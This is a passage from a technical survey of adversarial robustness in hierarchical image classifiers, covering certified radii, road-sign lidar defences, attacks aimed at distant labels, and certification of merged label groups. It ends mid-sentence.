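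Two things make $r_2$ less of an obstacle than it looks. First, the vehicle leaf was never trained on cats but must still assign a cat some vehicle label, so it may well output "truck" already, in which case $r_2$ is zero. For a group with a single label, $r_2$ is always zero because there is no second decision to change. Any input that the lidar root classifies as an octagon is labeled a stop sign. Second, under $L_\infty$ an attacker can change every coordinate by the full allowed amount at once, so two changes to separate coordinates have a combined size of only $\max(r_1, r_2)$, the same as in the best shared case.

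Separately trained networks can respond to different directions even when they read the same pixels. In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) trained ten networks on CIFAR-10, one per label, each deciding only whether an image has that label. The combined classifier returns the label whose network is most confident. For each image, they compared the gradient of the correct label's network with the gradients of the other nine. The largest of the nine cosines averaged about 0.2 across images. Attacking all ten networks together fooled the classifier on 3,641 images. Attacking one network at a time fooled it on 3,263, nearly all of which were also among the 3,641. The ten networks were not arranged as a root and leaves, but for a cosine of 0.2 the table gives a value of 0.46, a little over halfway from the minimum to the value for separate features.

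### Fewer labels, wider margins

Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that a leaf is also harder to fool than a flat classifier because it has fewer labels. Removing labels can lower but not raise the runner-up's score, so the margin stays the same or grows, and so does the certified radius of Hein and Andriushchenko.

How much the margin grows depends on which labels are removed. In the running example, cat scores 5, dog 4, truck 1 and ship 0. Restricting the choice to animals removes truck and ship, but dog is still the runner-up, so the margin stays at 1. With a group of cat and truck, the margin would be 4. Sensible groups put similar labels together, so they tend to keep the runner-up and remove labels that already scored much lower. Chandrasekaran and colleagues saw this with round road signs, where the certificates grew less than for triangular signs because the runner-up was usually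 another round sign.

The grouping therefore involves a trade-off between making the root's task easier and making the leaves' tasks easier. A leaf has to distinguish similar labels, such as cat and dog, if they share a group, and the root has to distinguish them if they don't.

The margin argument applies when some labels are removed but the scores for the rest stay the same. A leaf trained afresh on its own labels has different scores, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, trained nine classifiers of handwritten digits, from one trained on only 0 and 1 up to one trained on all ten digits. Accuracy under attack fell as digits were added, even when every classifier had the same total of 10,000 training images. Their attack took a single gradient step, so the test was weak. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019),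 in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, used stronger attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers and found the same downward trend, though it was somewhat noisy.

In both experiments, however, adding a label also adds new test images and gives the attacker another way to succeed. Qian and colleagues avoided this problem by judging every network on the same two-way distinction. For a label such as dog, one network learned "dog or not", another learned dog, cat and "other", and so on up to all ten CIFAR-10 labels. An attack counted only if it turned a dog into something else or something else into a dog. They repeated this with 20 random orders of the labels. Networks with two or four labels were clearly more robust than those with ten, but networks with six were hardly more robust. Under ordinary training, without attacked images, the finer labels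 slightly improved accuracy. The robustness results are good evidence for training the root on groups directly instead of inferring the group from a flat classifier's label.

A more recent result is consistent with this but harder to interpret. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, computed perturbations on ImageNet classifiers and used them to attack other models. Accuracy fell by 31 percentage points for models with two labels, 38 for models with 14 and 50 for models with 25. They conclude that two-label models are inherently more robust. But a model that guesses at random is still right half the time with two labels and only 4% of the time with 25, so some of the difference would appear even if the perturbations did equal damage.

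### A certificate that renormalizing makes too large

For the road signs, Chandrasekaran and colleagues certified the leaves by randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an image. They obtained the leaves in two ways. The first was to retrain a classifier on the signs of one shape. The second was to keep the flat classifier, discard the probabilities of signs with other shapes, and rescale the rest to sum to 1. They preferred the second because retraining lowered the certificate for many individual signs.

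The second method appears to overstate the radius. Suppose the flat classifier labels 50% of the noisy copies cat, 10% dog, 30% truck and 10% ship, and the root has already established that the image shows an animal.

| Probabilities used | Cat | Runner-up | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four labels | 0.50 | 0.30 (truck) | 0.26σ |
| Animals only | 0.50 | 0.10 (dog) | 0.64σ |
| Animals only, renormalized | 0.83 | 0.17 (dog) | 0.97σ |

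The step from 0.26σ to 0.64σ is sound because the smoothing theorem bounds how fast cat's share can fall and dog's can rise, and truck doesn't matter as long as the root's prediction doesn't change. The step to 0.97σ is not justified. It only divides both shares by 0.6, which leaves the larger share larger. The renormalized classifier therefore returns the same label as the one in the second row on every image, so the two are equally robust.

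The larger radius is wrong for some base classifiers. One such classifier uses only an image's position along a single direction, measured from the original image. It returns cat below 0, dog above 1.28σ, and a vehicle in between. At the original image this gives 50% cat, 10% dog and 40% vehicles, as in the example. If the image moves 0.7σ along that direction, the shares become 24% cat, 28% dog and 48% vehicles. The best animal label is then dog, even though 0.7σ is within the supposed radius of 0.97σ. This illustrates the result of Cohen and colleagues that the shares alone cannot justify a radius larger than the theorem's.

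The objection depends on when the renormalizing happens. Chandrasekaran and colleagues define the probabilities as shares of noisy copies and describe rescaling those shares, which is the case above. They also remark, correctly for rescaled shares, that renormalizing can only increase the certificate. If the program instead excluded the vehicle labels for each noisy copy before recording its label, the theorem would apply directly to the new shares. The 40% of copies that had been labelled as vehicles would then go to cat or dog. If they split five to one, the radius of 0.97σ would be valid. If they all went to dog, cat and dog would tie and the radius would be zero. Nobody can determine the split from the original shares, so the program has to count again, which takes no retraining.

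### Tests on digits and photographs

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested the design on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the root and leaves taking the same pixels as input. They grouped the CIFAR-10 labels into six animals and four vehicles because a flat network under adversarial training mostly confused labels within those groups. They trained every part with a faster variant of adversarial training. They then attacked with PGD, using 20 steps and perturbations of up to 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and 40 steps and much larger perturbations of up to 0.47 for MNIST.

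| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | MNIST, unaltered | MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root, 2 groups | 96.57 | 84.25 | 98.51 | 93.68 |
| Leaf, 4 labels | 93.48 | 69.04 | 98.37 | 86.95 |
| Leaf, 6 labels | 80.72 | 40.78 | 98.52 | 85.81 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 38.77% for the flat classifier to 45.46% for the two-stage one. On MNIST, it fell from 87.13% to 84.72%, but the paper's appendix gives the flat classifier 82.35%. With that figure, the two-stage classifier would gain about 2.4 points instead of losing them. If 87.13% is correct, the two-stage classifier could not have matched the flat one even with a perfect root, because its two leaves average only about 86%.

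The CIFAR-10 gain is probably due in large part to a weak flat classifier. A published benchmark figure is 44.72%. Qian and colleagues got 43.2% from a flat ResNet-18 with the same budget and number of steps, and Mądry and colleagues had reached 45.8% with a flat network in 2017.

The root's row is more relevant to targeted attacks. PGD failed to move 84% of the CIFAR-10 images out of their group, while the whole classifier kept the right fine label for only 45%. Most of the errors must therefore have been within the group, such as a cat labelled as a dog. The design is supposed to provide this confinement, but the evidence for it is failed attacks, not a proof. Some of the confinement might also occur without a root because of how the groups were chosen, and designers can train a flat classifier against cross-group errors too.

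Qian and colleagues tried nearly the same thing and got a worse result. They built a two-stage CIFAR-10 classifier from three ResNet-18 networks, all adversarially trained with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, and compared it with a flat ResNet-18. Their attack targeted the root first and, if that failed, the leaf. It reduced the two-stage classifier's accuracy below that of the flat one. They describe such attacks as simple and seem to expect that a joint attack would do more damage. But by the argument about the weakest part, if the attacker accepts any error, a joint attack can help only by making up for a poor search.

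They also compared two groupings. When the groups were animals and objects, the root was much more robust than the leaves. When the groups were the first five and last five CIFAR-10 labels, which separated cat from dog, the root was easy to attack and the whole classifier was less robust. Easily confused labels are therefore vulnerable whether or not they share a group, but separating them lets an attacker change the group as well as the label.

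Smoothed leaves did better than the adversarially trained ones. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 leaves for randomized smoothing, the average certified radius grew by 7% to 22% for vehicles and 8% to 15% for animals, depending on the noise level. The share of images labeled correctly also rose, for instance from 79.6% to 85.9% for vehicles at a noise level of 0.5. The objection to renormalizing doesn't apply here, because the leaves were retrained. But the radii are for the leaves alone. The root had no certificate, so the radii hold for the whole classifier only on images where the root is at least as robust.

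### Tests on road signs

The road-sign certificates mostly come from renormalized leaves. The first version of the paper reports an average increase of more than 60% for triangular signs, and of more than 80% for speed-limit signs when the car also uses its location to narrow down the options. On signs recorded during real drives around Karlsruhe, the increases were smaller, between 12% and 19% for round signs and between 2% and 27% for triangular ones. Individual signs varied widely around the averages, with most gaining little and a few gaining almost sevenfold.

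Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that often none of a sign's noisy copies are classified as a sign of another shape, so renormalizing has no effect. The inflated certificates are therefore confined to signs with some copies classified as another shape. Dropping a runner-up of another shape also brings the largest legitimate gains for these signs, and the published averages don't separate those gains from the inflation. Overall certified accuracy was only comparable to that of the flat classifier.

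The retrained leaves avoid this problem. At the lowest noise level, certified accuracy rose from 82.6% to 88.6% for round signs and from 76.8% to 82.9% for triangular signs. At the highest noise level, it rose by 11 points for round signs but fell by one point for triangular signs.

Confining an attack to one group then depends on the lidar root, which identified the shape correctly 98.42% of the time without an attack. Its input is a point cloud, a list of measured positions in space. Direct attacks on the point clouds succeeded between 32% and 98% of the time, depending on the target shape, so the software itself was not robust for some shapes. This matters most for groups with one label, because the shape alone determines the label there.

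The defence relies on an attacker on the street being unable to edit a point cloud. In the first version of the paper, standard attacks on the lidar data moved points by an average of 20 to 74 centimetres and altered between 6% and 30% of them. To achieve that physically, someone would have to bend or drill the sign beyond recognition. In tests on real signs, printed adversarial stickers left no trace in the lidar's depth measurements, and neither did transparent plastic or glass. Metal shapes fixed behind a sign changed its apparent outline, but they reflected the laser differently from the sign, which made them detectable. An attacker could use metal that matched the sign's reflectivity, but a passer-by would probably notice it.

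These experiments support a narrower claim than the formal guarantee. They suggest that a passive attacker who only alters objects will find the shape hard to change. Chandrasekaran and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who interfere with the sensor itself, for example by firing a laser at it. Still, separate sensors are the best available way to get separate features. A sticker that fools the camera does not affect the lidar, so the attacker has to solve two different physical problems.

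### Recent tests, and features in common

Later experiments attacked two-stage image classifiers whose roots have no such sensor. In *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers*, Heidarizadeh, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) sorted 393 ImageNet labels into eight groups, including fish, birds, clothes and vehicles, and trained a root and eight leaves without any defence. The root was 96% accurate on unaltered images. Depending on the attack, its decision changed for 87% to 100% of images. With the group held fixed, the leaf's decision changed for 96% to 100%. In one example, the attack shifted the root's attention from a car to the person inside, and the root's answer changed from "vehicle" to "clothes".

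Fooling the root took larger perturbations than fooling the leaf. For DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, the average $L_2$ change was 0.45% of the image's own $L_2$ norm for the root and 0.20% for the leaf. With PGD, the largest change to any pixel value was about three times as big for the root. Choosing broad, easily distinguished groups therefore made the required perturbations two to three times as large, but they were still tiny. Without robust training, this increase is far too small to confine attackers to one group of labels.

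Outside image recognition, *Robust and Explainable Divide-and-Conquer Learning for Intrusion Detection* (2026) tests a system that sends network traffic to one of several local classifiers. The attack first tried to send a record to the wrong classifier and, if that failed, attacked the classifier that received it. The system held up at least as well as six alternatives, including a deep network and a different kind of hierarchy, though all of them lost a good deal of accuracy. The attack changed random subsets of features and used no gradients, so a stronger attack might change the ranking.

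The closest thing to a test of shared features comes from models that match images with text. Such a model reduces an image to one list of numbers and compares it with the text for each label, so "animal" and "cat" are both judged from the same list. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports that models adversarially trained on fine labels had poor robustness on the groups above them, so defending fine decisions does not necessarily protect coarse decisions built on the same features.

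The same study computed perturbations against the group labels and found that a considerable share of them also changed the fine label. In the earlier example, this overlap would let an attacker reduce the perturbation size from 0.5 towards 0.4. However, reaching a chosen fine label is harder than changing it to just any other. To determine how much sharing features reduces robustness, researchers would need to measure $r_1$, $r_2$ and the perturbation size needed to change both decisions on the same images, with a common feature extractor and with separate ones. No such measurement seems to have been published.

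## Attacks that aim outside the correct group, and training against them

An untargeted attack on a picture of a cat is more likely to produce "dog" than "truck". The attack tends to end at the wrong label that is easiest to reach, which is often in the same group. A classifier can therefore seem to resist errors outside the correct group only because the attack wasn't designed to cause them.

*Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2020) sorts the 1,000 ImageNet labels into 11 groups, such as dogs, birds and vehicles. Against an undefended ResNet-50, an untargeted iterative attack similar to PGD changed the label of all 3,000 test images but moved only 40.5% of them into another group. A version aimed at the label with the lowest probability moved 96.9% of the images into another group. Nearly every image could therefore be moved to another group, even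 though the untargeted attack left most of them in their original one.

### Hierarchical adversarial examples

*Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* defines a hierarchical adversarial example as an altered image $x'$ that meets four conditions:

- The classifier labels the original image $x$ correctly, so $f(x) = y$.
- A person cannot tell $x'$ from $x$. In practice this means $\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon$.
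- The classifier labels the altered image incorrectly, so $f(x') \ne y$.
- The wrong label lies outside the group $G$ that contains $y$, so $f(x') \notin G$.

The first three conditions define an ordinary adversarial example. A correctly classified image has a hierarchical adversarial example exactly when some label outside $G$ is reachable. A certified root classifier rules this out.

The same study measured the share of errors that stayed within the correct group. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the share was 84% on unaltered images and 76% under untargeted PGD. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 fine labels in 20 groups, it was 36% and 39%. Picking wrong labels at random would give about 47% for CIFAR-10 and 4% for CIFAR-100. The attack caused many more errors, but a given error was about as likely to leave the group as an error on an unaltered image.

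The study's stricter test runs a targeted attack towards each fine label outside the image's correct group and stops at the first success. A CIFAR-10 cat image has four such targets, and every CIFAR-100 image has 95. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, 87.4% of images were still assigned to the correct group under the untargeted attack, but only 72.0% were under the stricter test.

*Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar criterion for adversarial images generated from a text description. It counts an attack as successful only if the classifier's answer differs conceptually from the description, based on a taxonomy of labels.

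### Choosing targets by their distance in a tree

With more than two levels of grouping, some errors outside the group are more serious than others. Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez measured this in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (2021), using iNaturalist-H, a collection of photographs of 1,010 species. Biological taxonomy groups the species by genus, family, order, class, phylum and kingdom. The distance between two species is the number of levels up to the lowest group that contains both, ranging from 1 for species in the same genus to 7 for species in different kingdoms.

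With a fifth label, frog, the labels in the running example form a small tree. Cat and dog are mammals, mammals and frogs are animals, and truck and ship are vehicles. Dog is at distance 1 from cat, frog at distance 2, and truck and ship at distance 3. The scores are 5 for cat, 4 for dog, 2 for frog, 1 for truck and 0 for ship.

Jeanneret and colleagues changed only the loss that PGD climbs. The ordinary loss compares the correct label's score with the scores of all the labels. Their near attack keeps only the wrong labels up to a chosen distance $h$, and their far attack keeps only those at distance $h$ or more:

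$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{far}}(x,y) = -\log\frac{e^{z_y}}{e^{z_y} + \sum_{j:\,d(y,j)\ge h} e^{z_j}}.$$

For the cat with $h = 3$, this is

$$-\log\frac{e^5}{e^5+e^1+e^0} \approx 0.025.$$

To increase this loss, the attack has to lower cat's score or raise those of truck and ship. The loss doesn't include the scores of dog and frog.

The node attack gives each group at a chosen level the highest score among its labels, then applies the ordinary loss to these group scores. Here, "animal" gets 5 from cat and "vehicle" gets 1 from truck.

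The table shows how each loss initially divides its upward push on scores among the wrong labels, measured by the gradient with respect to those scores.

| Wrong label | Distance from cat | Ordinary | Near, $h=1$ | Far, $h=3$ | Node, animal or vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 83% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Frog | 2 | 11% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Truck | 3 | 4% | 0 | 73% | 100% |
| Ship | 3 | 2% | 0 | 27% | 0 |

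The far attack can fail by raising truck above cat while the classifier still returns dog. With scores of 2 for cat, 4.5 for dog, 2 for frog, 3 for truck and 0 for ship, the far loss has risen from 0.025 to 1.35. The node loss is still only 0.20 because the best animal outscores the best vehicle, and the next step of the node attack would lower dog. Shamsabadi and colleagues address this problem by lowering the sum of all positive scores in the correct group. Their attack moved at least 99.9% of images out of the group, but it imitates photo filters and has no fixed budget, so this figure isn't comparable with those for small perturbations.

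Jeanneret and colleagues ran their attacks for 50 steps. The results below are for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with a budget of 4/255.

| Attack | Accuracy (%) | Average distance, all errors | Average distance, new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 3.21 | – |
| Near, same genus | 14.6 | 2.98 | 2.0 |
| Near, same kingdom | 12.3 | 3.17 | 3.0 |
| Ordinary PGD | 12.3 | 3.20 | 3.2 |
| Far, other phyla | 18.4 | 3.33 | 4.0 |
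| Node, orders | 16.4 | 3.41 | 4.3 |
| Node, kingdoms | 23.1 | 3.36 | 4.6 |

The published averages, in the third column, hardly differ because the network already misidentified 69% of the photographs before any attack. Subtracting those errors gives the last column, where the differences are much larger. The node attack on kingdoms caused fewer than half as many new errors as PGD, but its new errors were about 1.4 levels more distant.

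The far attack on other phyla aimed only at species at distance 6 or 7, but its new errors had an average distance of 4.0. Many of them must have been predictions of a closer relative, as in the dog example. Even the errors from the node attack on kingdoms averaged well below 7, so most of them stayed within the kingdom.

These attacks started only from correctly identified photographs. In a separate test, Jeanneret and colleagues also attacked photographs that the classifier had assigned to the wrong species but the right order, since an attack can still move these to the wrong order. They combined the node attack on orders with AutoAttack, a standard set of several attacks. The average distance over all errors was 4.32, up from 3.41 for the node attack in the table.

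### Training against distant errors

One response is to train separate networks for groups and fine labels. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* adversarially trains one root classifier and one leaf classifier per group, then multiplies their probabilities, so nothing guarantees that an attacked prediction stays in the correct group. The table compares this method with a flat network trained the same way, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The middle dataset uses 25 of the CIFAR-100 labels, in five groups.

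| Dataset | Design | Fine label correct, unaltered (%) | Group correct, untargeted attack (%) | Group correct, stricter attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Flat | 84.3 | 87.4 | 72.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Two-stage | 79.8 | 86.4 | 79.5 |
| 25 labels | Flat | 62.0 | 70.7 | 42.2 |
| 25 labels | Two-stage | 57.5 | 63.3 | 52.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Flat | 58.6 | 37.8 | 24.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Two-stage | 48.5 | 30.5 | 25.8 |

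On all three datasets, the flat network keeps more images in the correct group than the two-stage design does under the untargeted attack, but fewer under the stricter attack.

The two-stage design's advantage is doubtful on two of the datasets, however. On CIFAR-100, it shrinks to 0.4 points, or four of the 1,000 images tested, when each attack runs for 200 steps. On CIFAR-10, the flat network was a ResNet-34, while the two-stage design used several smaller ResNet-10s. In a separate experiment, a single flat ResNet-10 kept 77.4% of images in the correct group, so switching to the smaller network could account for most of the gain. The 25-label result is stronger, with an advantage of about 10 points, or 11 when both designs were trained with TRADES, which penalises differences between a network's outputs on original and attacked images.

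The two-stage design also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, by about 4.5 points on the two smaller datasets and 10 on CIFAR-100. The larger drop may occur because each of the 20 leaves is trained on only a twentieth of the images.

Two simpler methods that keep a flat network did worse. One replaces the untargeted attacks used in training with attacks aimed at a random label outside the group. On CIFAR-100, this kept more images in the correct group than ordinary adversarial training did under an untargeted test attack (41.3% vs. 37.8%), but fewer under the stricter attack (22.1% vs. 24.6%). This may be because a random target is seldom the outside label that is easiest to reach, so the network gets little training against attacks on that label.

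The other method adds a second term to the training loss. This term sums the fine-label probabilities in each group and penalises a low total for the correct group. On CIFAR-10, this raised the share of images in the correct group under an untargeted attack from 84.1% to 87.4%. Under the stricter attack, the share fell from 77.4% to 22.3%.

That drop also casts doubt on the untargeted test. An image classified outside its group also has the wrong fine label, so at most 22.3% of images can be safe from untargeted errors. The untargeted attack left 38.3% with the correct fine label, so it must have missed many errors, perhaps because the extra loss term made the gradients less useful to an attacker without making the network more robust.

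Jeanneret and colleagues instead trained their network to recognise kingdoms first, then phyla, and so on down to species, with adversarial training at every stage. When training moved down a level, each new label started with the weights of its parent. The last 65% of training was on species.

With the training settings held fixed at a budget of 4/255, teaching the groups first raised species accuracy from 29.6% to 34.1% on unaltered photographs and from 11.1% to 12.2% under PGD. The average distance of errors under attack fell from 3.25 to 3.01, but it fell by a similar amount without an attack, so the network seems to make closer mistakes in general rather than resist distant attacks in particular.

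When the experimenters spaced the moves evenly through training, accuracy on unaltered photographs was only 26.4%, probably because this left too little time for learning the species.

### Attacks on parent classes in vision-language models

Several defences fine-tune CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on attacked images. The attacks used in this training target only the fine labels, so the groups remain poorly protected. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* measures how well attacks on one level transfer to the other and proposes a remedy.

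The remedy is to train on several levels at once, using points in hyperbolic space. In this space, the room available grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches in a tree grows with depth. A general label can sit near the centre with more specific ones spread out towards the edge. Training works like this:

1. Write a text for each level above a photograph's fine label, for example "wolf", "canine", "mammal" and "animal". Turn the texts and photographs into points, with a penalty if a parent's text lies farther out than its child's.
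2. Average the points for photographs of wolves to represent "wolf", then average "wolf" and "dog" to represent "canine". The averages fall closer to the centre, where the general labels belong. This step is needed because the photographs come only with fine labels.
3. At each level, compute a loss that is large when the averaged point lies far from the correct text and close to other texts. Add up the losses, with more weight on the finer levels.
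4. Search for perturbations that increase this total, so that a single perturbation of a photograph attacks every level together.
5. Adjust the network to lower the loss on the attacked photographs.

The study also proves that the largest margin between labels grows without limit towards the edge of the hyperbolic space but stays bounded in the ordinary version. According to the paper, having different margins at different levels makes the training attacks more general. The theorem does not establish how large a perturbation an attacker would need.

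The experimenters trained on ImageNet and tested on 15 image collections using AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to only 1/255. In the table, TeCoA is one of the defences trained against attacks on fine labels. The second row adds groups in ordinary space, and the third also adds the study's other loss terms and a separately tuned setting for each level.

| Accuracy (%) | Fine, unaltered | Fine, attack on fine labels | Fine, attack on groups | Group, unaltered | Group, attack on groups | Group, attack on fine labels |
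|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 52.6 | 37.6 | 46.6 | 61.8 | 47.2 | 55.3 |
| Groups in ordinary space | 53.2 | 38.2 | 48.1 | 68.3 | 55.4 | 63.9 |
| Same, with tuning | 57.7 | 39.9 | 52.2 | 68.8 | 56.0 | 65.0 |
| Hyperbolic space | 62.1 | 42.7 | 63.3 | 71.7 | 57.1 | 66.4 |

For TeCoA, attacking the groups lowers fine accuracy by 6 points, compared with 15 for attacking the fine labels directly. Attacking the fine labels lowers group accuracy by 6.5 points, compared with 14.6 for attacking the groups directly. Each attack therefore also lowers accuracy on the other set of labels, but by less than half as much as a direct attack. That would be expected if the two decisions share some of their features.

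TeCoA is weak on groups only in comparison with training on groups, which gives 8 to 10 points more group accuracy under attack. Under direct attack, TeCoA keeps 76% of its group accuracy and 71% of its fine accuracy, so its group decision is no more fragile than its fine one.

Most of that improvement comes from better accuracy in general. The attack on groups removes 14.6 points from both TeCoA and the hyperbolic model, but the hyperbolic model starts 9.9 points higher. On fine labels, the direct attack removes 19.4 points from the hyperbolic model and 15.0 from TeCoA, though the hyperbolic model remains more accurate. Protecting the group does not visibly reduce fine accuracy here, unlike in the two-stage networks.

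Oddly, the hyperbolic model's fine accuracy is slightly higher under the attack on groups (63.3%) than on unaltered images (62.1%). The same attack cuts its group accuracy to 57.1%, so the model must give the correct fine label but the wrong group for at least 6% of images. For example, it might correctly label a picture of a cat but assign it to the vehicle group. Looking up the group of the predicted fine label would avoid those errors, although an attacker could then target the fine label instead.

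Training the hyperbolic model against attacks on fine labels alone gives 40.2% fine accuracy under AutoAttack. Attacking all levels together adds 2.5 points and takes only about 4% more training time. When the experimenters assigned 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels to random groups, accuracy under attack fell from 44.6% to 43.1%. The method thus tolerates many errors in the tree, but this result also leaves it unclear how much the correct groups contribute. AoS, a rival defence that uses no tree, reached 42.2% across the 15 collections, half a point less than the hyperbolic model, though it trains on many more variations of each image and text.

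### Whether fine labels protect the group

Training a network only on coarse labels, such as animal and vehicle, can make its decision between them more fragile than training it on the fine labels. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Feature Averaging* for one idealised kind of data.

The data form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions. The cluster centres lie in mutually perpendicular directions at distance $\sqrt d$ from the origin, and each example is a centre plus random noise. The clusters serve as fine labels and belong to two groups of similar size. A network with one hidden layer learns from these examples by gradient descent.

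If the network is trained only on the group labels, each hidden unit aligns with the average of the centres in one group. The network then classifies unaltered examples almost perfectly, but perturbations of size about $\sqrt{d/k}$ reduce its accuracy almost to zero. If it is trained on the cluster labels instead, each hidden unit aligns with a single centre. Adding up the cluster probabilities within each group then gives a group classifier that withstands perturbations of a size proportional to $\sqrt d$. No classifier can do better by more than a constant factor.

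The difference comes from how small changes add up. Suppose there are ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, five of them animals, and an example lies exactly at the cat centre. The attacker subtracts a tenth of every animal centre and adds a tenth of every vehicle centre. To a network that averages, each of the ten changes closes a tenth of the gap between the groups, including the changes that remove traces of dogs and horses that were never in the picture. Because the changes are perpendicular, their combined size is only

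$$\sqrt{10}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{3072}}{10} \approx 17.5.$$

A network with a separate unit for each cluster can compare its most active animal unit with its most active vehicle unit. Small traces of five different vehicles then don't add up, so the attacker has to make one vehicle unit as active as the cat unit. This takes a perturbation of about 39.2, half the distance between two cluster centres.

Fine labels alone don't guarantee this result. Li and colleagues constructed a network that identifies every cluster almost perfectly but still mixes in the group average, and is as fragile as the one trained on two labels. The benefit depends on gradient descent finding the separate features. Their proof that it does relies on strong assumptions: the cluster centres are exactly perpendicular, the initial weights are tiny, and $d$ grows at least as fast as $k^{10}$.

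They also tested the idea on real images by training ResNet-18 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with either ten labels or two. They then attacked the two-way decision with PGD at a range of $L_2$ budgets. To get a two-way decision from a ten-label network, they added up the scores of one group and subtracted those of the other. The ten-label networks were more robust on both datasets.

This test split MNIST into odd and even digits, and CIFAR-10 into its first five and last five labels, which separates cat from dog. These are not natural groups. A network trained to tell animals from vehicles might find good features for the whole group, so fine labels could help it less. The test also combined scores differently from the theorem. In the idealised ten-cluster example, adding up scores lets traces of several vehicles accumulate again and reduces the distance from 39.2 to about 22.6, which is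 still more than 17.5.

Qian and colleagues found that fewer labels made networks more robust at telling dogs from everything else. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes groups of similar size and "dog or not" puts one label against nine. Whether fine labels make a group decision more robust may therefore depend on how the labels are grouped.

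## Certificates for groups of labels and for chosen pairs

One can merge an existing classifier's labels into groups and certify the group decision without training a separate root, even if no fine label could be certified. Other proofs keep the labels separate and rule out only harmful confusions.

### Merging labels before counting votes

Suppose a smoothing program makes noisy copies of a street photograph with $\sigma = 0.25$, and the base classifier labels 45% of them "rider", 40% "person" and 15% "car". The program of Cohen and colleagues doesn't estimate the runner-up's share. It assumes that one other label could hold all the remaining votes, which gives a radius of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, and it abstains unless the top label has more than half. Neither "rider" nor "person" passes. If both count as "human", that label has 85% of the votes and a radius of

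$$0.25 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.85) = 0.25 \times 1.036 = 0.259.$$

This needs no new theorem, because a classifier followed by a fixed rule that replaces fine labels with groups is itself a classifier.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that comparing the top two shares directly can give a radius even when the top share is below one half. The table compares the possible guarantees, ignoring sampling error. The fine vote returns the most common fine label, and the merged vote returns the most common group.

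| Guarantee | Shares compared | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine vote stays "rider", one-half rule | 45% and 55% | none |
| Fine vote stays "rider", actual runner-up | 45% and 40% | 0.016 |
| Fine vote does not return "car" | 45% and 15% | 0.114 |
| Merged vote stays "human" | 85% and 15% | 0.259 |

The last guarantee excludes every label outside the group, but it allows any confusion between riders and persons. It also covers only the merged vote. For example, a base classifier might separate "car" from "human" by an image's position along one direction, and "rider" from "person" by its position along a perpendicular direction. If an attacker moves the image by 0.17 towards "car", the vote shares can become 36% car, 34% rider and 30% person. The merged vote is still "human", with 64%, but the fine vote is now "car". A system that needs a fine label must therefore choose the group first and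 then a label within it.

### Choosing a level for each pixel

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, apply merging to segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image. An earlier method by Fischer and colleagues, SegCertify, certifies a pixel if one fine label's share exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise abstains. Every certified pixel gets the same radius, $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, which is 0.17 for $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\tau = 0.75$. Anani and colleagues keep the threshold but let uncertain pixels take a coarser label from a tree:

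1. Make a few noisy copies of the image (ten in their tuning runs) and average the network's probabilities for each fine label at each pixel.
2. Subtract the second-highest average from the highest. If the gap is small, move the pixel to a coarser level. On Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes, a pixel keeps its fine labels only if the gap exceeds 0.25.
3. Take the fine label with the highest average and find its parent at the chosen level. This parent, for example "human", is the candidate.
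4. Make at least 100 new noisy copies, replace each predicted fine label with its parent at that level, and count the votes for the candidate.
5. Certify the candidate if a statistical test shows that its true share exceeds $\tau$. Otherwise abstain.

Step 4 needs new copies because reusing the old ones would bias the test. The program might choose a level that had received many votes by luck, then count those same votes as evidence. With new copies, it fixes the level and the candidate before it counts the votes used as evidence. Cohen and colleagues separate their samples for the same reason.

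When millions of pixels are tested, a few would also pass by chance. Anani and colleagues therefore divide the permitted error rate, 0.1%, by the number of pixels, which keeps the chance of even one false certificate in an image below 0.1%. For a Cityscapes image of 1,024 × 2,048 pixels, each test may then give a false certificate only about once in two billion times. With 100 copies and $\tau = 0.75$, at least 98 copies have to agree. A pixel whose true share for "human" is 85% would almost never pass, and would need about 650 copies for an even chance of passing. Merging labels therefore helps most when the group collects nearly all the votes.

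The formal guarantee holds each pixel at the level chosen for the original image. If the program were run on an attacked image, it would choose the levels again, and might return "rider" or abstain where it had returned "human". Apart from statistical error, it still could not certify "car" there, because "human" keeps more than half the votes within the radius and "car" would need more than 75%.

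Coarser labels are easier to certify but less informative, so Anani and colleagues score the results by Certified Information Gain. A correct certified label that covers $G$ of the $m$ fine labels scores

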